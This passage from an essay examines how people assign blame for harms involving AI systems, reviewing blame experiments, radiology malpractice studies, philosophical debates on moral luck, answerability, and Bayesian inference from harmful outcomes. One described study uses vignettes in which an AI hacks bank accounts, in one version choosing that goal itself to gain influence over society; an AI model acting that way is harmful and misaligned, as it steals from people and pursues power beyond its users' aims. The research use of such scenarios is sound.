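In the low-harm version, the team had put the wrong file numbers on applications, and colleagues had to work overtime to correct them. In the high-harm version, the team had falsified clients' financial information, and the clients received loans they could not afford.

| Share of responsibility given to the first employee | Partner is an AI | Partner is a human |
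|---|---|---|
| Low harm | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| High harm | 64.6 | 51.4 |

People held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI, and the amount of harm made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the inverse outcome effect. If people excuse an AI after serious harm, they should have put more responsibility on the employee in the high-harm version. However, Nyilasy and colleagues changed the error along with the harm, and falsifying a client's finances is worse than misnumbering a file, even if nobody suffers. The sliders also measured only how people divided responsibility, so the split would stay the same if participants blamed both partners twice as much after serious harm.

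Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift towards the employee to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free than a human colleague to make its own choices, and this perception accounted for a little under half of the shift. In three further experiments, people also assigned more responsibility to a person working with an AI than to one working with a human colleague, even when they had to imagine themselves in that role. In the first, people working with an AI took 48% of the responsibility for discriminatory lending on themselves, compared with 41% for people working with a colleague. The direction of the effect is surprising because most of us would rather blame a machine than ourselves.

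If blame depends on perceived autonomy, people should blame an AI more when it clearly makes its own decisions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this with a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and steals money. In one version, the user tells it to do so. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI chooses the method. In a third, the AI chooses both the goal and the method, to gain more influence over society. The account holders lose money in every version. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100.

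| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose to hack the banks | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked for money, the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both goal and method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants therefore shifted blame to the AI once it chose the crime, though giving it a more ambitious motive did not increase that blame. The bank employee's AI partner made no such choice, which may be why participants in that case blamed the human. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), an earlier set of studies, similarly proposes that people blame an AI system less if they think its programming limits what it can do.

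In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants gave an AI 74 points of blame for choosing to hack banks when a human asked it for money. When the roles were swapped, participants gave the human about 94. However, Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such leniency towards machines in stories about driving, medicine and the military. Their participants blamed whoever broke a norm, whether human or machine, and blamed one party less when they blamed the other more. The findings may differ because the studies used different stories, and it would be unwise to conclude from either that people are always softer or harsher on AI.

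People also blame developers, even though they are further from the harm. Carro and Lagnado added a developer who either found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, or never ran the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both cases, although the two stories also differed in what the user had asked for. Adding the developer reduced blame for the user and left blame for the AI largely unchanged. The harm never varied, so the experiment can't show whether people would have minded the missing tests if the AI had happened to behave well. As we saw with the driver and the pile of leaves, people are much more forgiving of carelessness that does no damage.

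### When one AI affects the reputation of others

People may also hold an AI's behaviour against other AI systems. In the experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), a chatbot or human assistant did something immoral or morally neutral. Participants attributed more "negative moral agency" (roughly, a capacity for wrongdoing) to the assistant after the immoral act, and the increase was larger for the chatbot. The paper's main conclusion is that humans judge all AIs for the actions of one.

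The experiments varied the act, not its result, so they do not measure outcome bias. But if spillover also follows accidents, luck would matter more. A developer whose system has a low error rate could lose the public's trust because a competitor's system hurt someone, possibly through bad luck. People would then be judging the developer's system by harm it did not cause, which is even weaker evidence of its quality than harm it caused itself.

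People sometimes have good reason to generalise from one AI system's error to another system. If two products run on the same model, an error in one is a reason to check the other. But someone who has only heard that "an AI" caused an accident can't tell whether that system has anything in common with the one they are judging.

### Doctors who overrule the AI

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues have studied how an AI's output affects blame for a human error. They asked members of the public to act as jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. Participants judged the doctor, not the AI or its developer, so the experiments show only how AI can make a doctor look more or less careful.

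In the first experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 US adults acted as mock jurors and judged whether a radiologist was liable for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some read that an AI system had detected the abnormality, some that the AI had missed it too, and some that the radiologist had not used AI. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had found the abnormality. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that they were less likely to do so when the radiologist and the AI had agreed. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something an AI has correctly found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

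One can defend the jurors here, because the AI's flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again that a colleague without AI never got. The strength of that warning depends on how often the AI's flags are wrong. Suppose that 1 in 100 scans shows a bleed, and that the AI flags 90% of the scans with a bleed and 5% of those without. Out of 10,000 scans, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495. About 85% of its flags would be false alarms, so radiologists would have to dismiss most of them to do their job properly, but jurors see only the flag that turned out to be right.

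Some participants in the first experiment learned the AI's error rates. According to *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, this made them less inclined to judge radiologists more harshly when they had disagreed with the AI. The expert's estimate in the flood experiment had a similar effect, but it gave the chance of harm, whereas jurors can use an AI's error rate to judge how seriously a careful doctor should have taken its advice.

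A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, kept the AI's output the same and varied what the radiologist did. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and has a brain scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives a blood thinner and suffers irreversible brain damage. Some of the 282 participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's output visible. Others were told that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

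Among people told that the radiologist had read the images once, 106 of 142 (about 75%) sided with the patient. Among those told that the radiologist had read them twice, 74 of 140 (about 53%) did. The true difference is plausibly between 11 and 33 percentage points. Because the error and the injury were the same in both versions, this is good evidence that people take the process into account even after a terrible result, although more than half still sided with the patient after two readings.

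It is less clear why the second reading helped. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, and that reading the scan once, with the AI's output in view, may look like passive deference. Deference is an odd explanation, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Jurors may have thought that two readings took more care than one. They may also have inferred that the bleed was hard to see, since the radiologist had missed it twice. That inference would be reasonable only if the radiologist really looked again rather than quickly confirming the first reading.

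Hospitals should be cautious about changing their procedures on this evidence alone. The participants read a short hypothetical case without sitting through a trial or deliberating with other jurors. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist if the AI had also missed the bleed. And a procedure that makes doctors look careful doesn't necessarily catch more bleeds. Hospitals would have to check that by comparing the error rates of the two ways of reading.

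## The moral luck debate: whether results should change blame

The experiments show that people often blame someone more after a bad result. Since 1976, when Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published a paper called "Moral Luck", philosophers have argued about whether a bad result should increase blame.

The dispute starts from the control principle, the claim that people are to blame only for what was under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that two people therefore deserve equal blame if they differ only in ways neither could control. The principle fits how we usually treat each other. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that someone pushed her, you will probably stop blaming her.

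Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, points out that we also break the principle all the time. Suppose two lorry drivers have both neglected to get their brakes checked. A child runs in front of the first driver, who can't stop in time and kills the child. The second driver never has to brake hard. Nagel thinks the first driver would blame himself for the death, while the second would have to blame himself only slightly, for the brakes. Yet they were equally negligent, and neither could control where children ran. They differ only in resultant luck, which is luck in how one's actions turn out rather than in one's character or situation. Moral luck exists if such luck can change how much blame someone deserves.

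Nagel doesn't think we can solve the problem of moral luck by dropping the control principle, because the principle seems right in each new case we apply it to. He also denies that the extra blame for a bad result is just a passing reaction to shock. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while still racing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if not. They reach this verdict before they know the ending, so hindsight can't explain it. But Nagel assumed that people would judge this way, and when Kneer and Machery showed people both endings of a similar story, most blamed the mother equally in each.

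### A driver who was not at fault

Williams's best-known example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone can regret that the accident happened, but only the driver can feel what Williams called agent-regret, which is regret at having done it himself. Agent-regret involves the thought that it would have been much better to have acted differently, and often a wish to make amends. Williams wrote that we feel sorry for the driver partly because "there is something special about his relation to this happening".

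Agent-regret is puzzling because, as Sussman (2014) notes in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, we expect a driver who accidentally kills someone to feel something like self-reproach even if he was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. Nagel argues that the driver will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for, so this is not yet a case of moral luck. Both sides of the debate can therefore accept agent-regret. People who deny moral luck can even use it to argue that we mistake the driver's special connection to the death for guilt. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* discusses how to respond to someone like this without blaming them, drawing on tort law and restorative justice.

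Williams was more interested in a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art. Williams thought that success could justify the painter's choice, although nobody could have known beforehand that he would succeed. Nagel objected that even if success determines how the painter feels about his choice, it doesn't make the justification a moral one. In a postscript published in 1993, Williams accepted that the control principle is built into morality. He concluded that morality can be free of luck only if it is not the most important value in our lives. Because this conclusion is about how much morality matters, it doesn't settle whether a careless driver who kills someone deserves more blame than one who doesn't.

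### Equal blame for unequal results

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor argue that the two drivers deserve equal blame. In their version, Arnold and Brian both drive home from a party knowing they are drunk, and run a red light. Arnold meets nobody, but Brian hits and kills a pedestrian.

Enoch and Marmor grant that Brian did something worse than Arnold, in the sense that an earthquake that kills many people is worse than one that kills few. But nobody blames an earthquake, so this can't show that Brian is more to blame. The fact that Brian killed someone and Arnold did not isn't enough either. If Brian's victim had been about to discover a cure for AIDS, Brian would also have prevented the cure, but few of us would blame him for millions of deaths. Enoch and Marmor think Brian is responsible for what he could have foreseen when he decided to drive, and a fatal accident was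 just as foreseeable for Arnold.

Someone who believes in moral luck could agree that Brian is to blame only for foreseeable harms, and add that a foreseeable harm increases his blame if it happens. The example of the cure doesn't rule out this view. Enoch and Marmor acknowledge that they are not trying to prove the control principle. They assume it is plausible enough to keep unless someone gives very strong reasons to drop it, and they argue that nobody has.

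They still have to explain why Brian seems worse. One explanation, from the philosophers Norvin Richards and Judith Jarvis Thomson among others, is that we rarely know exactly how reckless a driver was, and an accident is some evidence that he was more reckless. If we knew that Arnold and Brian had been equally reckless, we would have no reason to judge them differently.

The obvious objection is that the philosopher has already told us how reckless Brian was, though readers may not fully believe it. In the outcome bias experiments, people who read about a death tended to see the same conduct as more negligent. A more serious problem is that evidence of this kind is a poor basis for punishment. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis (1989) asks us to imagine that older criminals try harder on average than younger ones, and that age is a better guide to effort than success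 is. We would still think it unjust to give older criminals longer sentences for that reason. To judge how reckless Brian was, a court should look at his speed and blood alcohol, and not treat the death as settling the matter.

Michael Zimmerman offers a different explanation, which distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. Brian is responsible for more things than Arnold, including a death, but he is no more blameworthy. Someone who is to blame for two thefts is normally more blameworthy than someone who is to blame for one, because two thefts take two bad decisions. Brian's extra responsibility doesn't come from an extra bad decision, since he and Arnold each made the same one.

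Enoch and Marmor also separate how blameworthy someone is from how we should treat them. Punishment, anger and remorse can also depend on other things, such as deterrence or what the victim's family needs. Susan Wolf suggests that taking responsibility for the harm one causes is a virtue, somewhat like generosity, because it means giving more than justice requires. We would think badly of Brian if he felt no worse than Arnold.

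Darren Domsky replies that we think Brian *is* more blameworthy, as well as wanting him to feel worse. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, argues that once we admit Brian should blame himself more, we have no good reason to deny that he deserves more blame. This argument is strong against anyone who says that Brian should feel guiltier, but weaker against someone who says only that he should apologise, help the family and grieve over what he did, since the faultless lorry driver might do all of these things too.

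In 2019, Enoch gave the example of a basketball coach choosing a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her choice by the odds she knew, whether or not the ball goes in, so at least one kind of assessment does not depend on results. Enoch thinks we should care about moral assessments of this kind because they predict future behaviour better than a single result does. Others think blame has purposes besides prediction, in which case results might still matter.

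Matt Talbert (2024) compares two cases in which two assassins shoot the same victim. In the first, either bullet alone would have killed the victim, while in the second it took both. Theories of causation disagree about in which case each assassin contributed more to the death. Talbert finds it implausible that we would need to settle that dispute to know how blameworthy the assassins are. He concludes that if the size of their contribution doesn't affect their blame, neither does the death. This step is open to question, because causing a death could affect blame even if the size of the contribution didn't.

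### Why a bad result might add to blame

Moore defends moral luck by appealing to our reactions. We resent people who cause harm more than people who only risk it, and we feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm are more blameworthy. The argument depends on those reactions being reliable, and the evidence on hindsight bias is a reason to doubt them.

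Moore also thinks that philosophers use the word "luck" too broadly. Suppose two gunmen fire at their victims in the same way. One hits, and a freak gust of wind deflects the other's bullet. We wouldn't normally say that the successful gunman was lucky to avoid such a gust, or that he lacked control over the killing. According to Moore, morality should ignore freak events but need not ignore everything that someone couldn't control. Enoch and Marmor reply that the puzzle doesn't depend on how likely the result was, since neither gunman controlled the wind. Moore's point also seems less helpful where harm is rare. If only one AI error in 200 injures anyone, the injury looks more like a freak event than the normal result of the error.

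Michael Otsuka's version gives control a larger role. In his view, people are to blame only if they could have avoided blame altogether. A careful driver who hits a dog is blameless, but someone who knowingly drives recklessly is gambling, and deserves more blame if they kill a dog than if they don't. This explains why the faultless lorry driver and the drunk driver seem so different. However, a gambler who loses is no more foolish than one who wins the same bet, even though only the loser owes money. Likewise, the reckless driver who kills the dog may have more to answer for without being more blameworthy.

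Anyone who accepts moral luck should also be able to explain how much results matter, and Steven Sverdlik doubts that this is easy. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence and attempted crimes, people seem to judge roughly like this:

blame = fault × seriousness of what happened

The formula correctly gives the faultless lorry driver no blame, since his fault is zero. But taken literally, it also gives none to Arnold, who drove drunk through a red light. Someone who denied moral luck would replace the actual harm in the formula with the harm a driver could have expected, which would give Arnold and Brian the same nonzero score.

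### Luck before the decision

Luck affects more than results. Nagel gives the example of a man who became a concentration camp officer but might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Luck also shapes our character and, ultimately, everything that causes us to choose as we do. If we subtracted everything due to luck, Nagel says, the part of us that deserves blame would shrink "to an extensionless point". Many philosophers see this as the main problem with denying resultant luck, because if the control principle rules out blaming Brian more than Arnold, it seems to rule out blaming anyone for anything.

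According to Hartman's *Accepting Moral Luck*, the most popular view among philosophers who write about moral luck is that luck in character and circumstances can affect blame but luck in results cannot. Hartman thinks that all three can. He gives the example of two judges corrupt enough to take a bribe, only one of whom is offered one. On the popular view, the judge who takes the bribe is more blameworthy than the other, while Arnold and Brian are equally blameworthy.

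Moore thinks this position is inconsistent because "luck is luck", and if luck is irrelevant anywhere, it is irrelevant everywhere. Hartman supports Moore's conclusion but points out that this argument only restates it. Hartman's own argument, in a 2017 book, compares three would-be assassins. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but hits a passing bird, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman claims that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target because of luck. Since Off-Target and Bulls-Eye differ by luck in much the same way, Off-Target is probably less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

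Dana Nelkin replies that Sneezy and Off-Target may be equally blameworthy, because they had the same plan and intention. It is more convincing that circumstances affect blame in the case of the camp officer and his harmless counterpart, but those two differ in far more than a sneeze, so the comparison with Off-Target and Bulls-Eye is much weaker. Eduardo Rivera-López argues for treating the two kinds of luck differently because we could easily go on blaming people if we ignored luck in results, but could blame no one if we ignored luck in circumstances. Hartman thinks this assumes, without argument, that we should accept moral luck only where we can't do without it.

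Zimmerman, by contrast, applies the control principle almost everywhere. He thinks the judge who never got the offer is just as blameworthy as the one who took the bribe, though not *for* anything he did. Hartman argues that this leads to absurd cases of blame. In his example, Charles has never gambled recklessly, but if he lost his job he would gamble away the family's savings. An angel tells his wife this, and she blames him. Charles would be baffled, since he thinks such gambling is wrong and has no plans to do it. Hartman takes this as evidence that Charles isn't blameworthy, but concedes that it isn't proof, because there can be other reasons not to blame a blameworthy person.

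Cases like these, in which someone would have done the same thing in the same circumstances, show that the control principle is hard to apply consistently, but they don't show that Brian is worse than Arnold. The decision itself is a fairly natural place to stop excluding luck. Lewis points out that people who give in to temptation act differently from people who never meet it, whereas hitting or missing a target doesn't change how anyone acted. One can therefore judge people by their choices and what they knew at the time, without claiming that those choices were free of luck.

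### Punishment as a lottery

The law seems to treat results as relevant to blame. *Harm and Punishment* notes that most American states punish attempts less severely than completed crimes, which is hard to justify by the usual aims of criminal law, such as deterring crime and isolating dangerous people. However, the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws for American states, recommends the same punishment for at least some offences whether or not they succeed.

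Lewis describes two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. They are equally wicked and try equally hard, but Dee hits and Dum misses. Dee gets the death penalty and Dum a short prison sentence. None of the usual justifications for this difference satisfies Lewis. Some people say a criminal who has failed once needs a reason not to try again, but the law could provide that reason by punishing two attempts more severely than one, whether or not either succeeds. Deterrence doesn't explain the difference either, since people who attempt murder don't make a separate choice about whether to succeed.

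Lewis then suggests that we already punish attempted murder with a disguised lottery. He starts with an open lottery, in which anyone convicted of attempted murder, successful or not, draws straws. Someone who exposed a victim to an 80% risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and is executed if the straw is short. Lewis changes this system one step at a time. First, the state draws the straws before the trial instead of after it, and gives the winners a short prison sentence so that people take the verdict seriously. Then it replaces the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, it uses the original crime as its own re-enactment. The criminal is executed if the victim died and otherwise serves a short prison sentence, as happens to Dee and Dum. Lewis claims that no step makes the system less just, so our practice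 is as fair as the open lottery.

The lottery's one real advantage is that punishment increases with risk without anyone having to measure the risk. Suppose a court gives 20 years in prison for murder and 5 for a failed attempt. An attempt with an 80% chance of killing then carries an average sentence of 17 years (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5), compared with 11 years for an attempt with a 40% chance (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5).

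It is harder to say whether such a lottery is fair. In its favour, everyone who takes the same risk faces the same odds, and we often accept a lottery as equal treatment when we can't divide a burden. We also don't normally try to make equally guilty people suffer equally. For example, a cheerful prisoner does not get a longer sentence than a gloomy one. On the other hand, the state deliberately exposes equally guilty people to very unequal fates. Lewis thought the defence of the lottery had the stronger arguments, but on whether the practice is just, he concluded, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

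A student quoted in the class notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) objected that Lewis shows at most that such a lottery is acceptable and gives no reason to want one. The best reason is probably that risk is hard to measure. If a court could work out how dangerous each attempt was, it could sentence both men on that basis and would not need a lottery.

Enoch argues in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice* that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either. But Enoch and Marmor allow that two equally blameworthy people could merit different punishments for practical reasons. So even if Dee and Dum are equally blameworthy, we need a further argument to show that the law should treat them alike.

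### Applying the arguments to AI

These arguments are about what people deserve, so they don't obviously apply to an AI system. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that it can make sense to blame an AI system, for instance to change its behaviour, even if the system can't be blameworthy. They don't think such blame can serve as retribution, partly because it is hard to see how blame could hurt a present-day system. If the purpose of blame is to change behaviour, an error needs correcting as much when it happened to hurt nobody as when it injured someone.

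Blame in the ordinary sense falls on the people who built, released or used the system, so the arguments about Arnold and Brian apply fairly well. Three developers might each skip the same important safety test. The first developer's system turns out to have no serious defect. The second's has a dangerous one, but nobody gets hurt. The third's has the same defect and kills someone. If none of them could have known without the test whether their system was defective, they took the same risk, and the control principle implies that they are equally to blame.

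This is a problem for replacing harm with error rates as the measure of blame, because the first developer's system has a low error rate only by luck. A system's error rate reflects on its developer only as far as the developer knew about it, or could have found out and reduced it. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, argues that to meet our obligations to other people, we have to care about their welfare and also assess the circumstances and probabilities, allowing for our own fallibility. A developer who sincerely wants a safe product but never tests it has failed in that duty, however well the product works.

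A harmful result can also change what an operator knows. If two operators run the same system and one has an accident that reveals a defect, that operator now knows about a problem the other may not. Carrying on without a fix would be a new and worse decision. People who deny resultant luck can accept this, because the extra blame is for what the operator did after the accident.

Lewis's lottery carries over less well, because he was defending it for people who had done wrong. If all 1,000 operators in the earlier example were equally negligent, and a regulator punished only those whose systems injured someone, each operator would have had the same chance of punishment, about 39%, and the system would be fair in Lewis's sense. But if the operators had all taken reasonable care, none of them should have faced any chance of punishment.

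The risk may also be easier to measure with AI systems. Lewis thought a court could hardly ever work out how much danger a criminal had created. Nobody can replay a shooting, but investigators with the software and good records can run an AI system again on the same inputs, or on thousands of similar ones. They would still have to estimate how often its errors lead to harm, but even a rough estimate would weaken the case for leaving punishment to chance. Luck would also mostly even out for a company with as many uses as all 1,000 operators combined, so punishing it for each injury would leave little to chance.

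### Owing an answer without being at fault

Some accidents happen even though everyone took reasonable care. Many philosophers worry that AI will create responsibility gaps in such cases, because no human had enough control or foresight. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks we face the opposite problem, because many people are usually responsible, though not necessarily to blame.

Kiener is concerned with answerability, a kind of responsibility. People are answerable for a harm when others can properly ask them to explain their conduct and their reasons for it. Kiener proposes that people are answerable if they caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions, since he killed the child and every driver has a duty to guard against accidents. The child's parents are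 therefore entitled to an answer, perhaps just that he did all he could and is deeply sorry, but he can't dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him.

The argument builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a parent has a reason to take their children to the beach today but can't, the reason remains, and the parent should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way or at least apologise. Similarly, Kiener thinks that when precautions fail through bad luck, the driver should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. Refusing would be disrespectful and harm them further. Kiener calls this an inference to the best explanation, not a decisive proof. David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflected no judgement that the driver stands by or should reconsider.

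If the lorry drives itself, the people answerable may include the engineers, testers, safety consultants and users. Kiener imagines a car that crashes for two reasons. Carol's software sometimes misclassifies a brief gap in fog as a clear road and speeds the car up, and Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres with less grip on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Both Carol and Dan are answerable, and neither can avoid this by blaming the other.

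Luck still affects who has to answer. In another of Kiener's examples, Dan's settings cause a car to speed up, but if they hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have done so. Only Dan is answerable for the accident. This would be unfair if answering were a punishment, but Dan can avoid blame by showing he took proper care. Answerability is a poor way to find defects, though, because the victims have no claim to an explanation from Carol, even though her backup is just as faulty as it would have been if it had caused the crash.

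Victims can't question everyone who worked on a system, even if all of them are answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that people in a suitable position could volunteer to be held answerable, which would avoid singling anyone out unfairly. Kiener even suggests that if this worked, we might not need blame except where an inquiry finds that someone was at fault. That seems optimistic, since a family may want somebody to condemn their child's death as well as explain it.

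In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent answers emails and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She can't check each action without losing the benefit of the agent, so she sets rules in advance, including when it must ask her, and later reviews its logs and improves the rules. If the agent causes harm, she is answerable even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions before it acted. To answer usefully, she would need to know what rules she had set and what the agent did, so she has a reason to keep good records before anything goes wrong.

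## When a harmful result is evidence about the system

In the philosophers' example, we know from the start that Arnold and Brian were equally reckless, so we learn nothing more about either from the pedestrian's death. People who review AI systems rarely start with that kind of knowledge. If they don't know how often a system errs, or what its developer knew, what happened is evidence, and they would be wrong to ignore it.

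Baron and Hershey (1988), the psychologists best known for demonstrating outcome bias, accept this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They point out that someone judging a decision often doesn't know the odds the decision maker faced, and can reasonably raise their estimate of the risk after a bad outcome. Similarly, drawing a red card helps you estimate the odds of drawing another if you don't know how many cards in the deck are red, but not if you know it is an ordinary deck and you put each card back. Their experiments therefore stated the odds, such as the 8% of patients who die from the bypass operation.

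In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), Hershey and Baron asked when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome. According to Lipshitz's 1995 reply, which has the same title, they argued that research had failed to establish that such judgements are a bias. Lipshitz objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". The ordinary version is the fallacy of arguing that a decision was bad because its outcome was bad and bad decisions have bad outcomes.

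That argument is invalid as a proof, but a bad outcome can still make it more probable that the decision was bad. In *Hindsight Evidence*, a study of how American courts treat outcomes, Wittlin (2016) imagines 200 decisions, half of them bad. Three-quarters of the bad decisions turn out badly, and so do a quarter of the good ones. Of the 100 bad outcomes, 75 therefore follow bad decisions, so learning that a decision turned out badly should raise the estimated chance that it was bad from 50% to 75%. Lipshitz's worry has more force where bad decisions are rare. If only 20 of the 200 decisions were bad, most bad outcomes would follow good decisions, because 15 of the bad decisions and 45 of the 180 good ones would turn out badly.

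### One error and one injury

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of such a change. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for judging whether a system is bad is the chance of seeing the evidence if the system is bad, divided by the chance of seeing it if the system is good.

Suppose a good system errs once in 10,000 runs and a bad one errs once in 100. A hospital buys a system that it thinks has a 10% chance of being bad, perhaps because one in ten similar products turned out to be. The odds that the system is bad are therefore 1 to 9. The system then makes an error on its first run. A bad system is 100 times as likely as a good one to do that (0.01 ÷ 0.0001), so the odds become 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%.

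The hospital then learns that the error injured a patient. The injury is further evidence that the system is bad only if a bad system's errors are more likely than a good system's to injure people.

| What the hospital knows | Odds that the system is bad | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| It erred on its first run | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| The error hurt someone, and harm is equally likely after either system's errors | 100 to 9 | 92% |
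| The error hurt someone, and harm is five times likelier after a bad system's errors | 500 to 9 | 98% |
| The error hurt someone, and harm is five times likelier after a good system's errors | 20 to 9 | 69% |

The last row is possible, though it may look odd. A good person detector might miss only the hardest cases, such as someone lying on the track, while a bad one also misses many people standing safely on the platform. The good detector would make far fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be dangerous. An injury would then be a reason to suspect the system slightly less than before.

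So harm adds information only if it is connected to the system's quality beyond the error itself. Where passengers stand doesn't depend on how good the detector is, so a reviewer who already knows about the miss learns nothing more about the detector from the harm to the passenger. A harmless outcome usually adds little information too. Suppose that 1 in 40 of the bad system's errors injures someone, compared with 1 in 200 of the good system's. If the hospital's first error had hurt nobody, the chance that the system was bad would have fallen only from 91.7% to 91.6%, because nearly all of either system's errors are harmless.

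The size of the harm can be informative for the same reason. Wittlin compares three investment advisers, each with a client who asked for a safe investment. One client loses 2%, another 40% and the third 99%. Clients of competent advisers often lose 2% but seldom lose 40%, and a 99% loss may suggest fraud. But a worse result isn't always stronger evidence. A sponge left inside a patient after surgery may cause only discomfort, but it points to malpractice more clearly than a fatal heart attack does, because careful surgeons' patients also have heart attacks. American courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from this kind of accident alone, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

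The figures in the hospital example depend on the starting estimate. A hospital that had put the chance of a bad system at 1% would have reached only about 50% after the first error. Real systems don't come in just two grades, but Bayes' rule also works for a continuous range of error rates.

### What reviewers can learn from an injury

The hospital knew about the error before it heard about the injury. People often find out in the opposite order, because an injury is easier to notice than an error. If a detector misses a man on a platform, nobody will know unless someone compares its output with the picture, but if it misses a man on the track and the train hits him, there will be an investigation. For a reviewer with no record of errors, the injury is the first sign of an error, so it is as informative as the error would have been.

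A harmful result is most useful as evidence when it reveals an error that nobody was looking for. Suppose a railway has tested its detector on people standing, walking and lying down, but never on anyone in a wheelchair. Its measured error rate could be excellent and still leave out the error that injures a wheelchair user. After the injury, the railway can search old footage for the same error and count how often it occurred. That count is then a much better guide to the detector's quality than the injury is. Wittlin similarly argues that in trials, information about the outcome is most useful when there is no better evidence. It can also bring out better evidence, because it gives defendants a reason to produce records that could clear them.

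An injury also shows that whatever should have caught the error did not. Suppose the railway believes its remote supervisor catches 99% of the detector's misses, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the supervisor is overloaded and catches only half. It picks one miss in advance, for example in a planned drill, and the supervisor doesn't catch it. This failure is 50 times as likely if the supervisor is overloaded (0.5 ÷ 0.01), so the probability of overload rises from 10% to about 85%. The detector may be no worse than the railway thought, but the railway as a whole is more dangerous than it thought. A real miss that got past the supervisor would reveal the same failure even if the man on the track jumped clear.

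Harm can also reveal that the definition of an error is wrong. Imagine a program that looks for people on railway tracks, and a standard that counts a person as detected if the program marks them in at least one of ten images. The program marks a woman on the track only in the tenth image, when it is too late to brake, yet under the standard this is not an error. The railway would do better to conclude that the standard should have included a time limit than that she was unlucky. A reviewer who counted only errors as the standard defined them would never discover this, however many runs they examined.

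Results are much less useful for deciding how much risk to accept. Wittlin gives the example of a father who looks after his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette. He has a 52.6% chance of losing, and whether that is prudent doesn't depend on where the ball lands. An injury may show that a standard overlooked a danger or that the developer underestimated one. But if a railway knowingly accepted a risk of one serious accident in ten million hours, and one then happens, the accident doesn't show that the limit was too lax. People may still decide that it was, but they could have made the same argument before the accident.

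### Reviewing only the errors that reached a victim

Baron and Hershey remark that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. Reviewers therefore see a selected sample of cases and have to allow for how those cases were selected.

The error in the hospital example was strong evidence because it happened on the first run. Suppose instead that a reviewer knows only that a system injured at least one person in a million runs. As before, there is a 10% chance that the system is bad, and one error in 200 causes an injury in good and bad systems alike. A good system then has a 39% chance of causing at least one injury, like the operators in the earlier example, while a bad system is almost certain to cause one. The likelihood ratio is only about 2.5, so the chance that the system is bad rises from 10% to 22%. If the reviewer also knew that this was the *only*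 injury in the million runs, the system would almost certainly be good, because a bad one would have caused about 50. The same injury can therefore be evidence for or against a system, depending on what else the reviewer knows.

Reviewers can also count the same injury twice. Wittlin notes that most drivers who change lanes on a given day aren't negligent, but that negligence is much more common among those who hit another car. A juror who knows there was a collision should take this into account. Judge Richard Posner and the legal scholar Edward Cheng think instead that an unbiased court should start from even odds. Wittlin replies that artificially even odds make little sense if the aim is to find the truth. But a review board that follows Wittlin's advice needs to check where its starting figure comes from. If the board investigates only after injuries, and half of the systems it has investigated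 turned out to be bad, that 50% is already the rate among systems involved in an injury. The board shouldn't raise it because of the injury in the new case.

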